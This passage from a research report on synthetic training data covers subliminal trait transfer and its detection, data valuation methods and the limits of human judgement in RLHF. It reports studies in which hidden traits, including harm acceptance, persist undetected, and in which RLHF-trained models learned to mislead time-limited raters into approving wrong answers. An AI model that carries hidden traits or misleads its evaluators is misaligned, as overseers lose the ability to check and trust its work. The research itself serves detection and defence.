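where α controls the size of the change and the rank *r* limits its complexity. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. At much lower or higher ranks the effect weakened, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

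The effect also depended on context. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the same prompt preceded the questions, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model, without LoRA, and the preference still transferred. The claim in Nief and colleagues' title therefore does not hold as a general rule. Their finding about context is better supported, since other researchers have also seen the effect vanish when the system prompt changes.

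Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random draws that kept each number's overall frequency. In Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal came from how often each number appeared. In OLMo, another family of open models, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

Over many generations the trait seems to fade slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three chains of Qwen models. Each generation was a fresh copy trained on numbers that its predecessor generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed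 the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of an owl-loving teacher. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the untrained model made that model mention owls even without the system prompt. A behavioural test that finds no sign of a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

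### Does a different generator prevent it?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a developer could avoid the problem by using another company's generator, but later results are less reassuring. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on numbers generated by biased teachers and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable control model did.

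| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models does happen, but it is usually tiny compared with transfer between copies of the same model.

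Ordinary worked answers can have much larger effects. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for a business goal and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and maths questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained student models from other model families on these answers, then tested them on management decisions in which reaching a goal risked hurting someone. A Granite student avoided the harm in 51.5% of cases when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, and in 28.1% when trained on the other teacher's.

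With a Mistral model as the teacher, the effect was weaker and depended on the student. A different model can learn more from full sentences than from numbers, possibly including subtle differences in attitude. The mechanism may therefore not be the same as in the owl experiment, though the practical risk for a developer is similar.

### Detection and prevention

Tang and Yen tried masking the tokens at which their two teachers would have chosen differently, so that the student did not learn from those tokens. Only about 2% of tokens were masked. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers.

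| Student | Nothing masked | Random tokens masked | Differing tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference. Later training on safety preferences made students more careful overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than those of the unmodified one. The two teachers' students also still differed by 7 to 9 points when the students wrote their own text and the teacher only scored the tokens, a method similar to the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

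Other defences act during or after training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit the student's drift towards the trait as it learns. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of performance on the student's main task. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector that works almost perfectly on traits carried by the part of the model that turns its internal state into words. Traits carried deeper in the network, such as behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, remain hard to find.

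Most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method that doesn't, called STIFLE. One teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same student. A trait should change all the copies in much the same way, while useful skills change them by different amounts. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* describes how the changes vary between copies, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

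*S*⁻¹Δ̄

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 1.25, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see what the trait is, and remove it if necessary.

Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in this way and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. They tested only one Qwen model. The formula always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher, and a developer who downloads one finished dataset won't have them.

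None of these methods covers every case, so it makes sense to test the generator itself before using its data, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. This requires a record of which model wrote the data. A useful record would include the generator's exact version, any fine-tuning, the system prompt, the source documents and the filters. NVIDIA's model cards already list the generators, but the system prompt matters too, because it was the only difference between a biased teacher and a neutral one in the owl and dolphin experiments.

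## Measuring what generated data is worth

A dataset can be accurate, varied and free of hidden traits and still not be worth the cost of making it. Data value is the change in a trained model's performance that results from adding a piece or source of data. If *v*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained on the dataset *S*, the value of some new data *x* is

*v*(*S* with *x* added) − *v*(*S*)

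This value depends on what is already in *S*. A thousandth explanation of long division adds less than the first. It also depends on the model, the training budget and the test. ByteDance's rewritten text, for example, had positive value on benchmarks but negative value for predicting ordinary text. Value is therefore not the same as quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers do not agree on how to define quality.

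### Training matched models

The direct way to measure value is to train models that differ only in their data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* with more than 1,000 models of between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They used over 100,000 GPU-hours.

The human text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model turned some of it into clear, Wikipedia-like prose and some into questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the pages. In the main experiment, synthetic text of a single kind made up none, a third, two-thirds or all of each model's training data. The researchers measured each model's loss on 15 collections of human text.

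| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web pages | Best share in a finer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-like rewrites | No better than web pages | Better than web pages at one-third or two-thirds | About 30% throughout |
| Questions and answers | No better than web pages | Better than web pages at one-third or two-thirds | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web pages | Better at one-third, after about 20 billion tokens; worse at two-thirds | Under 5% in small runs, then rising |

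With larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. This speedup does not account for the cost of generating the rewritten text.

The 30% figure comes from about 400 extra models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens. It is only approximate, because the search tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Unfiltered web pages are also an easy baseline to improve on.

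In these experiments, every synthetic token replaces a new human one. That is the right comparison for a developer with plenty of human text. A developer who has run out would otherwise have to repeat old text, so the same synthetic data could be worth much more to them.

### Why there is no single best share

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied both situations, counting the computing power spent on rewriting in each model's budget. For the first, the researchers mixed educational web pages with FinePhrase, the rewrites that Hugging Face generated with its small SmolLM2 model. The best share of rewrites for predicting varied human text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10²² arithmetic operations. For maths and code, it rose to 100%.

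At that largest budget, they trained a model with 22 billion parameters on four shares, and 32% did best, as they had forecast. These are some of the results in bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Lower is better.

| Test text | Human pages only | 32% rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 |
| 4chan posts | 1.162 | 1.023 |
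| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| C4 (ordinary web pages) | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 |

Code accounts for a third of the average gain, while the rewrites produced no gain on ordinary web pages. The educational pages contain little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it, so some of what the rewrites added probably came from SmolLM2's own training data. Still, the new model wasn't limited to SmolLM2's performance, since it beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth as much training compute.

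For the second situation, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. The generator was the same size as the student and had learned from the same text, but was also briefly fine-tuned on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the best share of rewrites was 13% when the compute budget allowed three passes over the human text, and 71% when it allowed 24. Adding rewrites beat repeating the human text alone at every budget on maths and code, but only at budgets of more than six passes on general questions.

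Another way to express this is to ask how much new human text a synthetic token can replace. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the total worth of paraphrases levels off. If *r* is the amount of paraphrased text as a multiple of the original, the paraphrases are worth

*R* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*R*))

times the original, where *R* is the most they can ever be worth. Suppose *R* is 2. One paraphrase of everything is then worth 0.79 of an equally large new corpus, four paraphrases are worth 1.73, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Repeated text behaves similarly, with each repeat worth less than the last, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains.

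In experiments by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, *R* was smaller for larger models and for models with more human text per parameter. They projected from this that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The results for the 22-billion-parameter model contradict that as a general rule, which is not very surprising, since the projection was based on models of at most 600 million parameters. The projection may still hold for test text that closely resembles the source pages, and that model's result on C4 fits this well.

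### What a scaling law can forecast

Both projections rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The usual form is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other values come from the fit. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A researcher can fit a separate curve for each dataset and compare them at the size of the planned model.

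Extrapolating from smaller runs works very well over short ranges. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. Roberts and colleagues added terms for repetition and the share of rewrites, and their predictions were within 1.1% after a 33-fold increase in compute.

The best share of rewrites is harder to forecast than the loss. When human text was scarce, the fitted law predicted that 47% would be best for the 3-billion-parameter student at the two largest budgets, but 71% did better. The error raised the loss by only about 1%, because the loss changes slowly around the best share.

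Long extrapolations are much less trustworthy. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, introduced SynthLLM, a pipeline that finds mathematical web pages, combines concepts from several of them into new questions and has open models write the answers. They trained Llama models on growing amounts of this data and measured the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the models already knew some mathematics, the researchers used a modified law:

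error = *B* / (*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*

*D*ₗ stands for what the model had already learned. The largest real run used 4.5 billion tokens, and the curves predicted its results accurately. Everything to the right of the first column of numbers is a projection.

| Accuracy on MATH | 4.5 billion tokens | 50 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 60.0% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
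| 8B model | 71.3% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that improvement levels off near 300 billion tokens, but that is 67 times the largest amount tested. By 1 trillion tokens, the fitted curves put the smaller model ahead of the larger one, which is hard to believe of two models from the same family trained on the same data. More likely, the curves were too imprecise to show where either model would stop improving.

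The fitted floors also deserve suspicion. Kang and colleagues estimated that nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower floor than web pages alone, and took this as evidence against model collapse in a single round of training. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used over 2,000 models to fit curves to 23 versions of Common Crawl, 14 of them filtered and nine partly or wholly synthetic. Removing exact duplicates gave a floor of 0.05, and keeping only text with short sentences gave 1.35. A loss of 0.05 would mean giving the correct next token a typical probability of 95%, which is implausible for ordinary web text. The floor helps the curve fit the data, but it is a poor guide to the lowest loss that training on a dataset can reach.

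The curves for the 23 datasets often cross. The filter that gives the lowest loss in a small run may not do so in a large one, and the ranking also depends on whether compute, model size or the supply of text is the limiting factor. A small pilot at a single size can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset. Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves and testing at or near the intended scale.

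Mixtures of synthetic and human text again beat either alone, and the best mixing ratio changed with scale. The two studies share most of their authors and test the same three kinds of synthetic text, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

### Dividing the credit, and the problem of copies

When several suppliers contribute data to one model, someone may have to divide the credit among them. Suppose a model scores 0 with no data, 10 with human data alone, 6 with synthetic data alone, and 13 with both. Removing the synthetic data would lower the score by 3 points, and removing the human data would lower it by 7. Crediting each source with the drop its removal causes would assign 10 of the 13 points and leave 3 unassigned.

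The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, assigns all of them. It imagines adding the sources in every possible order and gives each source its average gain. With *n* sources, the value of source *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other sources, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of sources in it. The example has only two orders:

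- Human data first: it adds 10, then the synthetic data adds 3.
- Synthetic data first: it adds 6, then the human data adds 7.

The human data gets (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 and the synthetic data gets (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5.

Suppose the supplier of the synthetic data now submits an exact copy under another name. The model still scores 13. The three sources can be added in six orders. The human data comes first in two of them and adds 10, and in the other four it adds 7, so its credit falls to 8. Each copy comes first in two orders and adds 6, comes directly after the human data in one and adds 3, and adds nothing in the other three. Each copy's credit is therefore 15/6 = 2.5, or 5.0 for the pair. The supplier has gained half a point for a copy that added nothing to the model's score, and the owner of the human data has lost half a point.

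| Identical synthetic sets | Credit to human data | Combined credit to synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 7.0 | 6.0 |

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a copier's total always rises towards what its data would earn alone, which is 6 here. The effect is larger when the sources overlap more. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with identical data get half each, but if one submits a second copy, it gets two-thirds.

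A buyer can easily find exact copies of a dataset, but a generator can cheaply produce a hundred paraphrases of it, no two of which share a sentence. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes treating copies and sufficiently close variants as one unit before dividing the credit. This removes the reward for copying, but someone has to decide how similar two datasets must be to count as one. Rephrased text often improves a model, so a rule that groups too much would refuse to pay for useful work, while one that groups too little would pay for disguised copies. If each source were instead paid only for what the model would lose without it, two identical sets would both earn nothing, because removing either one would leave the other.

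The credits also depend on choices that have little to do with the data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that most contributors' payouts were highly sensitive to how the buyer defined performance, including how the buyer scored models trained on very few contributions. Experiments in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that adding noise to the test data pushed the training data's values towards zero.

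Calculating exact Shapley values requires a trained model for every possible combination of sources, which means about a million models for 20 sources and about 10⁶⁸ for the 226 datasets on Nemotron 3 Ultra's model card. In practice, researchers sample a limited number of orders in which sources are added and use much smaller models. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler approximation for large markets. If performance changes smoothly with the mix of data, a source's value is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by how far it differs from everyone else's data in ways that affect the test. A large synthetic set that resembles what other suppliers already offer would then earn very little.

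### Estimating the influence of one example

An influence estimate predicts how training on one example would change a model's loss on a test item, without retraining the model. Retraining it for each of a billion examples would be infeasible.

It uses gradients. An example's gradient lists how much the loss on that example would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. If a training example and a test item have similar gradients, a training step that lowers the loss on one will tend to lower it on the other. The estimate is

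influence = *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(training)

where *g* is a gradient and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move. A positive result predicts that the example helps.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A common approximation leaves out *H* and multiplies the two gradients. Even that is impractical if the gradients have to be stored. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that the gradients for 10,000 examples would take up about 140 terabytes.

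RISE uses only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a probability for each possible next token. The gradient at this layer is the product of two lists of numbers, the final state and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token. Both are available as soon as the model has processed the text. Compressing them cut storage by a factor of 28 to 112 compared with an earlier method, and RISE ran on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

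The researchers justify the choice of layer by showing that gradients are unusually large there. Other layers may still matter, since the traits that are hardest to detect in subliminal learning are carried deeper in the network. When RISE was tested on selecting text for further pretraining, the model trained on its selection had a perplexity on control data 2.8 times lower than with the comparison methods. The scores can therefore separate good text from bad, but choosing between two decent synthetic datasets is harder.

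Influence estimation also scores each example separately, so a thousand near-identical paraphrases will all get similar scores, even if a few would be enough.

### Does choosing by Shapley value beat choosing at random?

A developer who can train on only part of a dataset might calculate every example's Shapley value and keep the examples with the highest values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that several studies had found this method performed similarly to random selection for some datasets, performance measures and amounts of data kept.

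Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why. A single number hides what an example is good for. Suppose a test has two questions, and three training examples earn the following credits on them:

| Training example | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

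A developer with room for two examples would choose A and B, and the model would probably still fail question 2.

Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each test question and gives diminishing credit for help with a question that the chosen examples already cover. It adds examples one at a time to maximise

−Σ exp(−λ × total credit on the question)

where the sum covers all the test questions and λ controls how quickly the extra credit fades. With λ = 10, A and B score −1.00 while A and C score −0.07, so NASH picks A and C. Calculating the separate values takes almost no extra time, because the ordinary Shapley value is just their average.

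NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Shapley selection at every selection size in the main experiments, which ranged from simple classifiers to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. Ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes worse than random on clean data. It improved when the researchers added wrong labels, since a wrong label tends to hurt performance on every question and one number is enough to identify it.

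As of 2026, Shapley values are good at finding bad data but unreliable for choosing among good data, unless the method also accounts for overlap. This suggests that, for synthetic data, they are more useful for catching errors that a verifier missed than for choosing among correct but repetitive items. That is an inference from experiments on small tasks, which did not include pretraining or model-written text.

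### Cost per unit of improvement

Data that improves a model may still be a bad purchase. The figure a developer needs is

(cost of generation + checking + training) / improvement

The first two costs cover every item generated, including those that the filter rejects. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct items and 10% of wrong ones. With that verifier, a generator that is right 20% of the time has to produce 5.6 items on average for each correct one accepted, and a generator that is right 2% of the time has to produce 56.

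Roberts and colleagues give a simple way to compare the compute used to rewrite text with the compute used to train on it. Reading a source token and writing a new one takes about 4 operations per parameter of the generator, while training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter of the student.

| Generator | Student | Generating one token | Training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1B | 6.8 billion operations | 6 billion |
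| 1.7B | 22B | 6.8 billion | 132 billion |
| 7B | 1B | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| 70B | 22B | 280 billion | 132 billion |

Generating a token can take more compute than training a small student model on it. When a small generator supplies a large student, generation adds almost nothing to the total compute, which is one reason the best share of rewritten data rises with the compute budget.

The same arithmetic reduces the most striking result from Kang and colleagues, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times, to roughly 2 to 4 times. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 1-billion-parameter student and one-third rewritten text, generation raises the computation per training token from 6 billion to about 15 billion operations. The remaining speed-up is still worthwhile, and the return improves if several models train on the same rewrites. A larger generator would have reduced the speed-up for no benefit.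 In their tests with a 1-billion-parameter student, text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no better than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites were worse. The fact that a small generator is enough also explains why Hugging Face could make FinePhrase so cheaply.

Each further improvement also takes more data as a model gets better. In SynthLLM's projections for the 8-billion-parameter model, the first extra point of accuracy beyond the real data takes about 3 billion tokens. Between 50 and 250 billion tokens, a point takes about 70 billion, and between 300 billion and 1 trillion, it takes 700 billion. A developer deciding whether to generate more data needs to know how many tokens the next point will take, which the average number of tokens per point would hide.

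Measurement also takes a lot of compute. Kang and colleagues used nearly seven times as many GPU-hours for their experiments as Hugging Face did to generate all of FinePhrase, although the chips differed.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose setting the price of training data partly by its measured effect:

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × value score)

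The value score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it affects the price. The score combines the drop in performance when a small stand-in model trains without the source (35%), an automatic rating of the text (25%), an influence estimate (20%) and a Shapley value (20%). If the base price is $1 per million tokens and β is 1, a billion tokens with a score of 0.5 cost $1,500.

This is better than paying by volume alone, but a source that makes the model worse still earns $1,000 in this example because the score can't go below 0. The price also grows with the number of tokens, so a seller can earn more by padding a dataset unless the buyer removes the padding first.

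The evidence is also thin. The stand-in model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and the tests were tiny. In several subject areas, influence estimates ranked the sources in roughly the reverse order of their measured benefit. The stand-in's ranking agreed well with the measured benefit, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that both came from the same formula, so the agreement tested consistency, not whether the data would help a language model.

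To allow for the size of the buyer's real model, they multiply the measured gains by a scaling factor. The factor is the same for every source, so it cancels out when the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The prices therefore rest on the assumption that the best data for a tiny classifier is also the best for a large language model. The crossing curves found by Ardalani and colleagues are a good reason to doubt that.

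## Whether people can judge work beyond human examples

Measuring a dataset's value requires a way to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. In maths and coding, a program can often do this. For essays, advice or research plans, developers usually rely on people, most often by asking them which of two answers is better.

Choosing is usually easier than writing. Someone who couldn't write a good sonnet may still pick the better of two, so a model that learns from people's choices could write better sonnets than any of the people who chose. This works only as long as people can still choose correctly when the answers are better, longer or stranger than anything they could write.

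### How comparisons become a training signal

The usual method assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%.

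Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. For each pair that a person has judged, training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B. The penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

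The developer can then use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler option is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

Comparisons can establish that A is better than B without establishing that either is correct, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. The scores also hide disagreement. If half the raters always prefer the short answer and the other half the long one, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

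### Scores for answers that nobody has compared

Suppose people compare summaries of 50 to 150 words and tend to prefer the longer ones because they leave out less. A reward model that gives 0.02 points per word fits these choices well. It predicts that a 150-word summary will beat a 50-word one 88% of the time. It also predicts that a 1,000-word summary will beat a 150-word one almost every time, because it scores 17 points higher. Nothing in the data contradicts this second prediction, because no rater has seen a 1,000-word summary.

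*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A language model trained to score well on that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an extreme version of the problem, in which each answer's quality is independent of every other's. Comparisons then give no information about an answer that was not in any of them, and the best estimate of its quality is the average. Real reward models do better because similar answers tend to be similarly good. But outside the range of the comparisons, the score depends on how the reward model represents similarity, which no person has checked there.

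Training makes this worse than an ordinary forecasting problem because it pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, including those scored too high by mistake.

### Optimising too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

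The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original language model. The constant α sets how much optimisation helps at the start, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce that benefit. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and beyond α/β the answers are worse than with no optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*).

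Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training reward models on more comparisons improved the result and reduced over-optimisation, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true score would not produce the fall, because choosing answers the small model scored highly would still help. If the noise varied as much as the true score, half of any apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or other errors were involved.

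They could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues offer one. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the limit on the KL divergence, σ the spread in the quality of answers, and *p* the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Optimising harder could help the developer when *K* is the smaller term, but when the logarithm is smaller, it can't raise the ceiling and may do harm. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if *p* is 1, doubling the ceiling that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

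The experiment that tested this used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then measured the best result each one could achieve on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data clearly show that returns diminish fast but barely distinguish the predicted curve from a logarithm.

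Both studies compare small reward models with a larger one. They measure how badly a copy of a judge can fail, but not how often human judges are wrong.

### What people can and cannot judge

How much human judgement matters depends on the task, and three kinds of task need separate treatment.

For some tasks, a machine can determine whether an answer is correct. The Lean proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its length or author, though people still have some work to do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should first run certain tests on it if an AI wrote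 it. It adds that in many cases nobody has run these tests systematically.

For other tasks, people cannot produce the answer but can recognise it. For example, two experts understood the AI model's 3SUM proof well enough to simplify and strengthen it. Human comparisons are most valuable for tasks like this, because people can judge better work than they can produce.

People can sometimes make a useful judgement about an answer even when they cannot confirm it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted study of whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for urban employees raises older people's spending on outpatient care. People's coverage tended to change around retirement, and poor health can cause people to retire. Higher spending could therefore result from the insurance or from the illness, and even an advanced statistical method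 could not separate the two using these data. If a model had given a figure for the effect of the insurance, no reviewer could have confirmed it from the data, but a reviewer could have recognised that the data did not support any such figure.

Whether people can judge a task can depend on their time and expertise. A specialist with a week may recognise a correct answer that a paid rater with three minutes can't. But even careful reviewers could not decide about most of the suspicious patches they examined in the software audit described earlier. Yang and colleagues observe that when tasks are near or beyond the limit of what experts can do, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. Debate between models is one proposed way to provide that help.

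### Why more raters do not always help

If unreliable raters make independent errors, hiring more of them and taking a majority vote improves accuracy when each is right 55% of the time but reduces it when each is right only 45% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority is right, if each is right 55% of the time | Majority is right, if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
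| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Real raters' errors are rarely independent, because the same features of an answer mislead many people. Suppose each rater has a 75% chance of being right on 60% of the questions, but only a 25% chance on the other 40%, which are misleading. The average rater is then right 55% of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters would be right on almost all of the straightforward questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so it would be right about 60% of the time, and adding another thousand raters would not change that.

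Reward models behave similarly. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly where two answers were close in quality. The reward models still improved with more comparisons, following roughly the same curve, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and it will learn this more precisely as comparisons are added.

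### When training makes errors harder to see

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary RLHF can make a model better at misleading people without anyone intending it.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other from the preferences of users on a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. These raters could see the passage and earned more for correct decisions.

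In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote solutions to competition-style problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Instead, the model earned a reward when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

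Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct. In the table, a false approval is a wrong output that a rater accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Rater errors, before and after training | False approvals, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
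| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the reward in the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. This puts them in the right-hand column of the majority-vote table, where adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong if their errors are independent.

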